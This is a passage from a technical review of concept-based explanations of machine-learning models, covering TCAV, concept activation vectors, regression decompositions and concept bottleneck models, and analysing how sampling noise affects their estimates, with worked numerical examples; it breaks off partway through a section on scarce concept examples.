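# Concept-based explanations of predictive models and the noise in their estimates

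## What a concept explanation is and how it is computed

A concept-based explanation describes how much a human-understandable concept, such as "stripes" or "bone spurs", matters to the predictions of a trained machine-learning model. Such explanations are part of explainable AI, which aims to make trained models understandable to the people who build, use or regulate them. Most of the work deals with image classifiers, which are neural networks that take in the pixels of a picture and return a score for each class in a fixed list, such as "zebra" or "fire engine". Training on labelled pictures adjusts millions of numerical parameters in the network until the scores are accurate. Nobody programs in a rule about stripes, and no parameter is labelled as representing them.

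A concept explanation is also an estimate, and often a noisy one. An analyst usually computes it from a few dozen pictures that show the concept, a similar number of unrelated pictures and a simple statistical fit. Using different pictures or a different fit can change the explanation even when the model stays the same. Researchers agree that this happens but disagree about which step of the computation adds the most noise and whether more data would fix the problem.

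### The question, and what a heat map leaves out

The older way to explain an image classifier is a saliency map, which is a heat map over pixels. For one picture and one class, the analyst computes how much the class's score would change if each pixel changed slightly, and colours the pixels accordingly. On a photograph of a zebra, the map may highlight the flank. The viewer then knows where the sensitive pixels are, but has to guess whether the classifier is responding to the stripes, the contrast of black and white or the outline of a horse-like body, because all of these occupy roughly the same place.

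In a concept explanation, the analyst guesses that a concept matters to a model and tests whether the score for a class, such as "zebra", depends on that concept across pictures of the class. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced the best-known method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. They criticize heat maps partly because each map covers a single picture, so anyone who wants to know about a whole class must look through many maps and form an impression. The user also can't control which concept a map reflects.

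The researchers also tested whether heat maps show people what a network relies on. They built a dataset of three classes (zebra, cab, cucumber) with a caption at the bottom of each picture, and trained four networks on versions with different rates of wrong captions. A network could classify these pictures using the object, the caption or both, so the researchers checked whether each network's accuracy held up on pictures without captions. For cabs, all four networks relied more on the object. Fifty people recruited online then looked at heat maps from two of the networks and rated how important the object and the caption had been. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were highly confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

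The TCAV scores, by contrast, tracked the caption-free accuracy closely. The comparison is not quite equivalent, because the fifty participants rated only heat maps, while the researchers compared the concept scores directly with the accuracy figures. A later review, *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022), reports that people who saw TCAV scores almost always found the right answer, but the original paper describes no such group. The result is evidence against using heat maps to show people which of two overlapping cues a model relies on, but it is weaker evidence that people read concept scores well.

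### Representations, class scores and gradients

The computation needs some vocabulary. Call the model whose predictions are in question the *explained model*. A neural network works in layers, each of which turns a list of numbers into another list of numbers. For an input $x$ and a chosen layer, the list that comes out is the *representation* of $x$, written $h(x)$. The remaining layers turn the representation into one number for each class. That number is the *class score*, or logit: the raw output before the network converts its scores into probabilities. Writing $g_k$ for the layers above the chosen one, as far as they concern class $k$, the class score is

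$$f_k(x) = g_k(h(x)).$$

A layer's representation of an input is a long list of numbers. *FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) reports a length of 100,352 for the last convolutional layer of ResNet50, a standard image classifier, and over a million for a layer of a more recent one. Each input is a point in a space with that many dimensions, and a concept is assumed to correspond to a direction in this space.

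The *gradient* of the class score at an input lists how fast the score changes as each entry of the representation increases. Suppose the representation has two entries and the gradient is $(1, 0.5)$. Raising the first entry by 0.01 then raises the score by about 0.01, and raising the second by the same amount raises it by about 0.005.

Two vectors can be compared by their inner product (multiply entry by entry, then add) or by their *cosine similarity*, the inner product divided by the product of their lengths. Cosine similarity depends only on direction. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The vectors $(2, 0)$ and $(1, 0.5)$ have an inner product of 2 and a cosine similarity of about 0.89.

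### From examples to a direction

The analyst first chooses a layer. There is no single correct choice, and some concepts are easier to detect in certain layers than in others. In the networks Kim and colleagues examined, a simple classifier could detect colours from the representation at almost any layer, but it detected objects and people more accurately in later layers.

The analyst next collects inputs that show the concept, such as photographs of striped things, and *random examples*, which are inputs drawn without regard to the concept. Together they form the *concept dataset*. The concept need not be one of the model's training classes, and the pictures can come from outside its training data. Anyone with an image search engine can therefore test a concept, which is a large part of the method's appeal. Kim and colleagues used 30 pictures per concept for the class "dumbbell" and found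 that "arms" mattered more to it than the other concepts they tried. A common source of examples is Broden, a collection of images with labels for more than a thousand objects, parts, textures and colours. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) report in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* that it supplies about 50 examples for a typical concept. Random examples are much easier to obtain because nobody has to label them.

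Some analysts replace the random examples with examples of rival concepts. Kim and colleagues compared striped pictures with dotted and meshed ones in many of their tests, and *ConEx* (2026) draws its negative examples from image regions that show other concepts. In the stripes example, the direction then separates stripes from dots and mesh rather than from pictures in general.

The explained model then computes the representation of every example, and the analyst fits a *linear probe*: a linear classifier that predicts from the representation whether the concept is present. In general form, with label $y_j = 1$ for a concept example and $y_j = 0$ for a random one, the fit looks for the weights $v$ and offset $b$ that minimise

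$$\sum_{j} L\big(y_j,\; v \cdot h(x_j) + b\big),$$

where $L$ is a penalty for wrong or unsure answers. The set of points where $v \cdot h + b = 0$ is a flat boundary between the two groups, and $v$ is perpendicular to it. That weight vector, pointing towards the concept's side, is the *concept activation vector*, or CAV.

Three fits are usual.

- **Logistic regression** treats $1/(1+e^{-(v \cdot h + b)})$ as the probability that the concept is present and picks the weights that make the observed labels most likely, normally with an extra penalty that keeps the weights small.
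- **The linear support vector machine** looks for the boundary with the widest margin between the groups. Only the examples on the margin, inside it or on the wrong side of the boundary affect the result. The original TCAV software uses this fit by default.
- **The difference of means** involves no search at all. The analyst averages the representations of the concept examples, averages those of the random examples, and subtracts:

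$$v_C = \bar h_{\text{concept}} - \bar h_{\text{random}}.$$

The three methods are more similar than they look. FastCAV, the variant that Schmalwasser and colleagues propose, draws the vector from the mean of all examples to the mean of the concept examples. With equal numbers of concept and non-concept examples, this is exactly half the difference of means, so the direction is identical. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept activation vectors*, show that the vector from ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights) also approaches half the difference of means when the penalty is strong enough. Schmalwasser and colleagues argue that the support vector machine gives the same direction in very high dimensions if both groups follow a bell-shaped distribution with equal spread in every direction, and they acknowledge that these assumptions are strong. When the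 spread is unequal, the directions can differ, because logistic regression and the support vector machine account for the spread and the difference of means does not.

A CAV always comes out, whatever the examples. Sixty concept pictures and sixty random ones, the numbers that Schmalwasser and colleagues use, make 120 points in a space of perhaps 100,000 dimensions. In so roomy a space a flat boundary can separate practically any division of 120 points into two groups, including a division by coin toss. Perfect accuracy on the examples used for the fit is therefore no sign that the explained model represents the concept. Accuracy on examples kept out of the fit is much better evidence, and Kim and colleagues report accuracy of this kind. (They also guard against meaningless CAVs by repeating the fit with fresh random examples and applying a significance test.)

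Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *$\alpha$-TCAV*, distinguish whether a network encodes a concept from whether its prediction uses the concept. A probe's accuracy on new examples addresses only the first question, and the second requires a further step. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) gives an example in which "grass" may help to describe a network's internal activity on a picture of a St Bernard without being crucial to the prediction "St Bernard".

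With the CAV in hand, the analyst can score any input for the concept. The *concept activation* of $x$ is the inner product

$$a_C(x) = v_C \cdot h(x),$$

and it is larger the further the representation lies in the concept's direction. Cosine similarity gives a version that does not depend on the length of the vectors. Kim and colleagues used it to sort pictures as a check on their CAVs. When they sorted pictures of stripes by similarity to a CAV for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes. This is reassuring in one way, as the direction evidently has something to do with executives. It also shows how much can travel along with a concept. The examples were meant to convey an occupation, and what came out on top was suit fabric.

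### TCAV: how often the score rises along the direction

TCAV takes the further step with the gradient. Imagine moving the representation of a zebra picture a tiny distance along the CAV for stripes and watching the class score for "zebra". The rate at which it changes is the *concept sensitivity*:

$$S_{C,k}(x) = \lim_{\varepsilon \to 0} \frac{g_k\big(h(x) + \varepsilon v_C\big) - g_k\big(h(x)\big)}{\varepsilon} = \nabla g_k\big(h(x)\big) \cdot v_C.$$

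In practice, one computes the right-hand side, the dot product of the class score's gradient and the CAV. This gives one number per input for the whole concept. A heat map uses the same kind of derivative, taken with respect to single pixels.

To get from single inputs to a class, TCAV counts. Let $X_k$ be a set of inputs that belong to class $k$. The *TCAV score* is the share of them with a positive sensitivity:

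$$\text{TCAV}_{C,k} = \frac{\big|\{x \in X_k : S_{C,k}(x) > 0\}\big|}{|X_k|}.$$

A score near 1 means that moving towards the concept raises the class score for almost every input. A score near 0 means that it raises the class score for almost none, and a score around 0.5 means that it has no consistent effect.

In an example with two-dimensional representations, the concept examples have mean $(3, 1)$ and the random examples have mean $(1, 1)$. Subtracting the second mean from the first gives the CAV $(2, 0)$, since the groups' means differ only in the first coordinate. The next step uses the gradient of the class score at each of four inputs of the class.

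| Input | Gradient | Sensitivity (gradient · CAV) | Positive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.5) | 2 | yes |
| 2 | (0.5, 0.2) | 1 | yes |
| 3 | (0.1, −0.3) | 0.2 | yes |
| 4 | (−0.5, 0.1) | −1 | no |

Three of the four sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75.

The third input counts as much as the first, although its sensitivity is a tenth of the size, because the score uses only the sign of each sensitivity. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that one could use a measure that takes magnitude into account, but they value the share of positive signs because it is easy to interpret. Conveniently, the score also doesn't depend on the CAV's length, because changing the length doesn't change any signs. Their definition of sensitivity assumes a CAV of length 1, which here would be $(1, 0)$. The sensitivities would then be 1, 0.5, 0.1 and −0.5, and the score would still be 0.75.

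The sensitivity is a derivative, so it gives the effect of an infinitesimal step along the CAV from the input's current representation. It may not predict how the class score would change if the stripes in a photograph of a zebra were painted over, because that would move the representation a long way and the score may change nonlinearly over that distance. The step is also taken in the explained model's internal activations, and it need not lead to the representation of any real picture.

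The method gave results that look sensible on two widely used image classifiers. Red mattered for fire engines and stripes for zebras. Some results were less welcome, such as "female" being highly relevant to the class "apron". Kim and colleagues also tried TCAV on a model that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe). A type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher grade had a relatively high score for grade 1, and the model often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. The medical expert they consulted said she would like to make the model give the aneurysms less weight at that grade. Most people have this kind of correction in mind for concept explanations, and it presupposes that the score reflects the model and not the particular pictures used to compute the CAV.

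### Regression: splitting the score among a list of concepts

TCAV takes one concept at a time. A second family of methods starts from a list, the *concept set*, and asks how well a weighted sum of concept activations reproduces the class score:

$$f_k(x) \approx b_k + \sum_{j=1}^{m} w_{kj}\, a_j(x).$$

Here $a_j(x)$ is the concept activation of input $x$ for the $j$-th of $m$ concepts. The analyst runs the model being explained on a collection of inputs called the *probe dataset* and records the class scores and concept activations. The analyst then fits the weights $w_{kj}$ by regression and reports them as the explanation. *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware* (Piratla, Heo and colleagues, 2023) describes both families as the same two steps, estimating concept activations for each example and then aggregating them into a statement about the model. The families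 differ in how they aggregate.

A simpler variant does without CAVs. If people have already labelled the concepts in the probe dataset, the analyst can regress the explained model's prediction on the labels themselves. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, do this for a network that recognises types of scene, with a penalty that favours explanations with few concepts. Their explanation of the prediction "bedroom" begins with +4.2 for bed, −1.5 for coffee table, +1.3 for sky and −1.3 for sofa, and carries on through 37 concepts in all. Nothing in this variant touches the inside of the network. It measures how predictions go together with labelled objects, and a concept can earn a weight because it tends to appear alongside whatever the network really responds to. (Why sky should count towards a bedroom is anyone's guess.)

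Another member of the family works directly on the network's last layer, and there the algebra is exact. Zhou and colleagues proposed it in 2018 under the name Interpretable Basis Decomposition. In the last layer, the class score is already a weighted sum of the entries of the representation, $f_k(x) = u_k \cdot h(x) + b_k$, where $u_k$ is the network's own weight vector for the class. The method rewrites this vector as a combination of CAVs plus a remainder:

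$$u_k = \sum_j \alpha_{kj} v_j + r_k.$$

Yeh and colleagues require the coefficients $\alpha_{kj}$ to be nonnegative, because negative ones are harder to interpret, and allow only a limited number of them to be nonzero. Taking the inner product of both sides with $h(x)$ turns the decomposition of the vector into a decomposition of the score. Each concept contributes $\alpha_{kj} a_j(x)$, and the remainder contributes $r_k \cdot h(x)$, the part of the score that the listed concepts do not explain.

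In the two-dimensional example, suppose the class's weight vector is $(1, 0.5)$ and the only concept on the list has the CAV $(2, 0)$. The best coefficient is 0.5 and the remainder is $(0, 0.5)$. An input with representation $(3, 1)$ has a concept activation of 6, so the concept contributes 3 to its score and the remainder contributes 0.5. Together they give the network's score of 3.5, leaving aside the constant $b_k$. TCAV would be of little use at this layer because the gradient is $(1, 0.5)$ for every input. All inputs therefore have the same sensitivity to a given CAV, and the TCAV score for that CAV can only be 0 or 1.

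Regression weights and TCAV scores are both called *importance scores*, but they mean different things. A weight has a size as well as a sign, and it depends on which other concepts are on the list. In the bedroom explanation, the weight of −1.3 for "sofa" is the effect of a sofa when the labels for bed, coffee table and the other concepts stay fixed. If "bed" were removed from the list, its share would shift to other concepts or go unexplained. The TCAV score for "sofa" would not change, provided the random examples stayed the same. A weight also describes a class rather than a single image. For one image, the relevant quantity is the product of weight and activation. *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns against judging a concept's importance for an image from its activation alone, since a high activation with a tiny weight adds almost nothing to the score.

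### Concept bottleneck models

In concept bottleneck models, the designer builds the concepts into the model from the start. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, train one part of a network to predict concepts from the input ("bone spurs", "wing colour") and another part to predict the class from those predicted concepts alone. The two parts can be trained separately, one after the other, or jointly with a setting that trades accuracy on concepts against accuracy on the task. Since every prediction passes through the concepts, a radiologist who sees that the model has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur can correct that value and get a new prediction. The loss of accuracy was small or absent in their tests. On knee X-rays the jointly trained version did slightly better than an ordinary network, and on 200 species of birds it got 19.9% of pictures wrong, against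 17.5%. Linear probes on the ordinary bird network misjudged 9.3% of the concept labels, against about 3% for the bottleneck models, so the concepts were much harder to recover from a network that had not been trained on them. A bottleneck does not guarantee that its concepts mean what their names suggest. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) found that the concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input. A bottleneck model also explains only its own predictions, so training one tells a hospital nothing about a classifier it already runs, a limitation that Piratla and colleagues note in general terms.

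*Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) describes a hybrid method that keeps the body of an existing network and trains a new, simple predictor on concept activations. It computes these activations from the network's representations using a set of CAVs, or text descriptions of the concepts when labelled examples are lacking. If the predictor is fitted to the true classes, its weights describe a new classifier. If it is fitted to the old network's outputs instead, its weights are a regression explanation of that network, of the kind described above.

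### Where error can enter

An estimate can be wrong because of sampling noise or systematic error, which need different remedies. *Sampling noise* is the variation that comes from which examples happened to be drawn. A second batch of random pictures will have a slightly different mean from the first, so the CAV will point in a slightly different direction. Averaging over more pictures reduces this variation. *Systematic error* remains however many examples one draws in the same way. If every picture of stripes comes from a clothing catalogue, the CAV will be partly a direction for fabric, and adding ten thousand more pictures from the catalogue will only make the estimate of that direction more precise. Repeating the computation reveals sampling noise, because the results differ, but it doesn't reveal systematic error.

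Each choice that the analyst makes along the way can let in one kind of error or both.

| Choice | What the analyst settles | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Which inputs, and how many, stand for the concept and for its absence | The CAV |
| Labels | Who or what decides that an input shows the concept | The CAV; in regressions on labels, the weights directly |
| Probe | Logistic regression, support vector machine or difference of means, and any penalty on the weights | The direction of the CAV |
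| Layer | Where to split the explained model | The representations, the gradients and thus every later step |
| Probe dataset | The inputs on which the explained model runs | The share of positive sensitivities, or the regression weights; often the labels too |
| Concept set | Which concepts are on the list | How a regression divides the score; which concepts an explanation can mention at all |

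## The view that the noise comes from which examples are drawn, and how many

The simplest explanation for the noise in concept explanations is that analysts compute them from small samples. Much of the noise would then be easy to reduce, because random examples need no labels, so an analyst can draw thousands of them or repeat the whole computation with fresh batches. Wenkmann and Garreau give the most detailed version of this account. Their results are well supported for the CAV but less so for the TCAV score, and they do not account for the part of the noise that random examples cannot remove.

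### A second draw in the worked example

In the two-dimensional example, the concept examples had mean $(3, 1)$, the random examples had mean $(1, 1)$, and the CAV was $(2, 0)$. Suppose the analyst draws a second batch of random examples, and their mean is $(1, 0)$. The explained model, the concept examples and the four inputs of the class stay the same. The new CAV is $(3, 1) - (1, 0) = (2, 1)$.

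| Input | Gradient | Sensitivity, first draw | Sensitivity, second draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.5) | 2 | 2.5 |
| 2 | (0.5, 0.2) | 1 | 1.2 |
| 3 | (0.1, −0.3) | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| 4 | (−0.5, 0.1) | −1 | −0.9 |

Only two of the four sensitivities are now positive, so the TCAV score falls from 0.75 to 0.50. An analyst would conclude from the first score that the concept usually raises the class score, but from the second that it has no consistent effect. Yet the two CAVs are fairly similar (cosine similarity 0.89). The third input's sensitivity moved less than the first input's did, but it changed sign because it started close to zero.

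With only four inputs, one change of sign changes the score by 0.25. A real class has more pictures, but that helps less than one might expect, because every picture's sensitivity depends on the same CAV, and the sensitivities of pictures with similar gradients tend to change sign together. Wenkmann and Garreau give scores of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in another as an example of the disagreement practitioners may see.

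### Repeated runs and the t-test

To guard against meaningless CAVs, Kim and colleagues fit the CAV many times, typically 500, each time against a new batch of random examples. A meaningful concept should give scores that behave consistently from run to run. They check this with a two-sided t-test of the hypothesis that the average score is 0.5. With $R$ runs, an average score $\bar T$ and a standard deviation $s_T$ between runs, the test statistic is

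$$t = \frac{\bar T - 0.5}{s_T/\sqrt{R}}.$$

They also use a stricter significance threshold because they test two hypotheses, and they report only the CAVs that passed. The official software averages the scores over the runs.

A significant result rules out the explanation that the scores scatter around 0.5 and their average differs from it only because of which random examples were drawn, but it doesn't show that the concept matters much. For example, if the scores of 500 runs have a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error is about 0.0045. An average of 0.52 then gives $t \approx 4.5$, which is overwhelming evidence of an effect, even though the effect is negligible.

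The test also does not account for the concept examples that the runs share. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) describes the usual practice, in which every run uses the same concept examples and only the random ones change. (It uses 30 runs and compares the scores with those of CAVs fitted between pairs of random sets, instead of with 0.5.) The spread between runs therefore does not show how the scores would change with a different set of concept examples.

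Reusing the same concept pictures in every run can make even a meaningless concept look significant. Suppose the 50 "concept" pictures are themselves a random selection, and each run computes the CAV by subtracting the mean of 50 fresh random pictures from the mean of the concept pictures. The concept pictures' mean differs from the true average by chance, and this error enters the CAV in every run. The fresh pictures add an error of about the same size that changes each time. About half of the CAV's squared length is therefore common to all runs. If the representations vary in many directions, two of these CAVs will have a cosine similarity of about 0.5, compared with near 0 for unrelated directions. Their TCAV scores can then agree on a value well away from 0.5, and adding more runs makes that result more significant.

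*Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) found that TCAV's t-test had a false positive rate of 100% on the concepts it considered, and attributed this to the test underestimating how much the scores of meaningless vectors vary. It proposed a permutation test, which had a false positive rate of 0% on the same concepts. The analyst repeatedly shuffles the labels in the concept dataset, so that the "concept" side becomes a mixture, fits a vector to each shuffled version, and checks whether the real result differs significantly from the shuffled results. Because shuffling changes both sides of the dataset, the comparison includes variation that is missed when the concept side is fixed. For anyone who relies on a significance test for TCAV, this one is preferable.

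### How fast the CAV settles

Kim and colleagues' remedy leaves open how many runs to do and how many random examples to use in each. Wenkmann and Garreau approach the second question mathematically. They hold $n$ concept examples fixed, draw $N$ random examples independently from the training distribution, fit the probe by logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, and let $N$ grow. Their theorem needs four assumptions:

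- The random examples surround the concept examples' average. Whichever way one looks from that average in representation space, at least some fixed share of the random examples lies in that direction.
- The probe's offset keeps pace with the growing imbalance. As concept examples become a vanishing share of the data, the baseline probability that the probe gives them shrinks in proportion to $1/N$.
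- The CAV approaches some fixed vector $v_\infty$ as $N$ grows.
- Extreme representations are rare enough, as they are when activations have an upper limit.

Under these assumptions,

$$\sqrt{N}\,(v_N - v_\infty) \;\to\; \mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma),$$

where $v_N$ is the CAV from $N$ random examples. In words, the deviation of the CAV from its limit follows a bell curve for large $N$, with a covariance of about $\Sigma/N$. To get one number for the variability, Wenkmann and Garreau add up the variances of all the entries of the vector (the *trace* of the covariance matrix, written $\operatorname{tr}$). Given one further technical condition, this total falls as $1/N$. Ten times as many random examples leave a tenth of the variance. The typical distance from the limit is its square root and shrinks more slowly, so halving that distance takes four times as many examples.

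The result depends mostly on the third assumption, as the paper acknowledges. The theorem assumes that the CAV converges to $v_\infty$ and derives how fast it does so. It does not establish whether $v_\infty$ is a good direction for the concept.

The proof also shows that once $N$ is very large, the concept examples affect the CAV only through their number and their average representation. Logistic regression in effect gives more weight to random examples that lie further along the CAV, and the CAV converges to the vector for which the weighted average of the random examples matches the average of the concept examples, apart from a correction for the penalty. So if the concept examples drawn have an unrepresentative average, adding more random examples doesn't remove the resulting error.

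For the difference of means, a few lines of algebra replace the theorem. The concept mean is fixed, and the mean of $N$ independent random examples has covariance $\Sigma_z/N$, where $\Sigma_z$ is the covariance of a single random example's representation. So

$$\operatorname{tr}\operatorname{Cov}(v_N) = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_z)}{N}$$

for every $N$, large or small. An analyst who wants the variance to stay below some target $\tau$ needs $N \ge \operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_z)/\tau$ random examples, and can estimate $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_z)$ from the representations already computed. Wenkmann and Garreau prove $1/N$ results for the support vector machine too, and for a method that represents a concept by a curved region instead of a direction.

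Each sensitivity is an inner product with the CAV, so its variance falls at the same rate as the CAV's. It is about $V/N$, where $V = \nabla g_k^\top \Sigma\, \nabla g_k$ depends on the input but not on $N$.

### What the measurements show

Wenkmann and Garreau tested the theory with $N$ between 10 and 300. For each value, they computed 50 CAVs and measured how much the vectors varied, then repeated this ten times. They sampled the random examples from pools ranging from 1,000 for images to 50,000 for text. For images, they used textures such as "striped" and "dotted" on ResNet50 and other classifiers. For tabular data, they used a small network that predicts income from census data, with "male" and "female" as concepts. For text, they used film reviews, two language models and hand-picked sets of positive, negative and neutral adjectives. They also examined two models that combine images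 and text.

They fitted curves of the form $a/N + b$ to the results. For one layer of the language model BERT, using the difference of means, the curve was $2.42/N$, with $b$ practically zero. The variance there falls from 0.24 at $N = 10$ to 0.008 at $N = 300$, which matches the curve.

The other fits follow the law less closely. The curves for one layer of ResNet50 give these values:

| Fit | Fitted curve | Value at N = 10 | Value at N = 300 |
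|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 7.24/N + 0.0106 | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Logistic regression | 7.71/N + 0.0999 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| Support vector machine | 3.01/N + 0.488 | 0.79 | 0.50 |

A pure $1/N$ law would divide the variance by 30 over this range. The variance falls by a factor of about 21 for the difference of means and about 7 for logistic regression. For the support vector machine, it falls by little more than a third. Wenkmann and Garreau describe the decline as roughly $1/N$ for every fit and explain the slower cases by noting that the theory concerns very large $N$. Their explanation may be right, but the data up to $N = 300$ hardly support a $1/N$ description of the support vector machine, which is the original software's default. Part of the remaining variation may come from the fitting itself, since the software processes the examples in a random order, and drawing more examples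 would not necessarily remove it.

In further tests on the tabular data, the layer, the scaling of the representations and the strength of the penalty all changed the size of the variance, but not its downward trend. A value of $N$ that is large enough for one layer may therefore be too small for another. The random starting point of the fit made almost no difference.

The total variance also depends on the length of the CAVs. Halving the length of every CAV would cut the variance to a quarter without making the directions agree any better. *Knowledge graphs for empirical concept retrieval* (2024) draws the negative examples ten times and compares the resulting CAVs by cosine similarity, which does not depend on their length.

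### Why the TCAV score can stay noisy

Wenkmann and Garreau found that the variance of the TCAV score often fell at first and then levelled off, even while the variance of the CAV kept falling. They attribute this to "borderline points", pictures of the class whose sensitivity is at or near zero. The score counts only the signs of the sensitivities, so a tiny change in the CAV can flip a borderline picture's contribution from 0 to 1. Because these pictures share one CAV, their flips do not cancel out. On this argument, the variance of the score never goes to zero.

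The formula for the sensitivities allows a check. Take a picture whose sensitivity approaches $S$ as $N$ grows. At a finite $N$ its sensitivity varies around $S$ with variance $V/N$, so the probability that it has the wrong sign is

$$\Phi\!\left(-|S|\sqrt{N/V}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. If $S^2/V = 0.01$, the probability is 16% at $N = 100$, 2% at $N = 400$ and about 0.1% at $N = 900$. However small $S$ is, the flipping eventually stops. It persists only if $S$ is exactly zero, which requires the gradient to be exactly perpendicular to the limiting CAV. (A picture with no gradient at all is harmless, because its sensitivity is zero for every CAV and it never counts as positive.) Pictures *near* the boundary therefore cannot produce a permanent plateau.

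The variance of a picture's vote can fall so slowly as $N$ grows that it looks constant on a graph. With $S^2/V = 0.001$, the probability of the wrong sign is 46% at $N = 10$ and still 29% at $N = 300$, so the variance falls only from 0.25 to 0.21.

The variance of a whole class's score should also fall roughly as $1/N$ if the limiting sensitivities of its pictures are spread smoothly around zero, without a pile-up at zero itself. Noise in the CAV moves each sensitivity by roughly $\sqrt{V/N}$, so the sensitivities that might change sign are mainly those within about that distance of zero. Their share of the class shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$. The score can hardly move by more than this share, so its variance should fall about as fast as the square of the share.

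Wenkmann and Garreau's curves fit this explanation fairly well. For a second BERT layer, the variance of the TCAV score with the difference of means follows $0.449/N$, and the fitted constant is below one ten-millionth, so there is no plateau. With logistic regression on the same layer, the curve is $0.329/N + 0.0226$, which leaves a standard deviation of about 0.15 at $N = 300$. On the ResNet50 layer in the table, the constant for the score is 0.0003 with the difference of means, 0.0013 with logistic regression and 0.0031 with the support vector machine. The three methods rank in the same order for the CAVs. Much of the plateau thus seems to come from CAVs that have not yet converged, and less of it from borderline pictures. Curves fitted to values of $N$ up to 300 cannot settle the matter, but they give little reason to think that more data would fail to reduce the noise in TCAV scores.

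Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, reach a similar conclusion from a model in which each sensitivity follows a bell curve. They find that the variance of a picture's vote stays at its maximum of 1/4 only when the underlying sensitivity is zero, and vanishes otherwise. In their experiments on bird photographs, with ten attributes, ten species and 250 redraws at each setting, the variance of the class score fell as the total number of examples rose from 40 to 400, although generally more slowly than the variance of the CAV. They still regard the hard count of signs as a flaw, because an analyst most needs a reliable answer for concepts with weak effects.

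### Many small runs or one large one

For a stable direction, which is useful for steering a model by adding the CAV to its activations, for instance, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend using the difference of means with as many random examples as is practical. For a stable TCAV score, they recommend dividing the random examples among several runs of modest size and averaging the scores.

The first piece of advice is well supported. In the tabular tests, the difference of means had the lowest variability for any given computing time. Schmalwasser and colleagues tested their variant, which gives the same direction, on a range of image classifiers and found it 46 times as fast as the support vector machine on average and almost 64 times at best. (Wenkmann and Garreau mistakenly cite the average as a gain over logistic regression.) A mean requires one pass through the representations, whereas the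 fastest support vector machine fit that Schmalwasser and colleagues tried goes through them repeatedly, adjusting the boundary each time. The time saved can be used for a larger $N$.

The second piece of advice relies on the standard fact that averaging $s$ independent scores with the same variance divides that variance by $s$. When Wenkmann and Garreau split 2,000 random examples into more and more runs, the variance of the average fell. But each run then has fewer examples, so each CAV is noisier. This changes the value around which the scores vary, and averaging doesn't undo that change.

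The next table uses the formula for the probability of the wrong sign to compare two pictures with a budget of 400 random examples. One picture has a positive $S$ and $S^2/V = 0.01$, and the other is exactly neutral.

| Division of the budget | Positive picture: expected vote | Positive picture: variance | Neutral picture: variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 run of 400 | 0.98 | 0.022 | 0.250 |
| 4 runs of 100 | 0.84 | 0.033 | 0.063 |
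| 16 runs of 25 | 0.69 | 0.013 | 0.016 |

Splitting clearly helps for the neutral picture, since its expected vote is 0.5 however the analyst divides the budget. For the positive picture, whose vote ought to be 1, four runs give a larger variance than one run and an expected vote further from 1. Sixteen runs give a smaller variance, but the expected vote is only 0.69. Two analysts could each report a very steady average and still disagree because one used 25 random examples per run and the other 400, and neither would discover the cause by repeating the runs. Schnoor and colleagues prove for single pictures that splitting a fixed budget pulls the expected vote towards 1/2 unless the picture is neutral. In the score of a class, the pulls on positive and negative pictures may partly cancel.

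Their alternative, α-TCAV, spends the whole budget on one CAV and softens the count. In place of 1 for a positive sensitivity and 0 for a negative one, each picture contributes

$$\Phi\!\left(\kappa\, S_{C,k}(x)/\tau_x\right),$$

where $\tau_x$ is the standard deviation of that picture's sensitivity, computed from an estimate of the CAV's covariance, and $\kappa$ sets how sharply the contribution moves from 0 to 1. With $\kappa = 1$ the contribution is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive, given the observed one and no prior opinion.

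If each entry of the CAV in the worked example varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.5, the third input contributes 0.90 in the first draw and 0.26 in the second, and the other three contribute almost the same as before. The class score goes from 0.72 to 0.57 instead of from 0.75 to 0.50.

A smaller value, $\kappa = 1/\sqrt{s-1}$, reproduces the expected score of $s$ separate runs with no more variance than those runs, and about a third less for a neutral picture. In the bird experiments, ordinary TCAV was the most variable method throughout, and this version was the least variable. The ranking of the concepts hardly changed, so softening the count mostly affects how much confidence a score suggests and seldom affects which concept ranks first.

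If an analyst wants the score that a very large sample would give, pooling the examples is the better use of a fixed budget. Separate runs are still useful for measuring the noise, which a single score does not reveal. An analyst who averages over runs should report $N$ along with the average.

### The floor set by scarce concept examples

The theorem treats the concept pictures as given. In practice they are a sample too: another analyst searching for "striped" would find other photographs and arrive at a different limit $v_\infty$. For the difference of means, the effect is easy to derive. Let $\bar x$ be the mean representation of $n$ concept examples and $\bar z$ that of $N$ random ones, all drawn independently. The variance of a difference between independent quantities is the sum of their variances, so

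$$\operatorname{tr}\operatorname{Cov}(\bar x - \bar z) = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_x)}{n} + \frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_z)}{N},$$

where $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance of a single concept example's representation. Schnoor and colleagues derive the full covariance matrix in the same form. As $N$ grows, the second term vanishes and the first stays.

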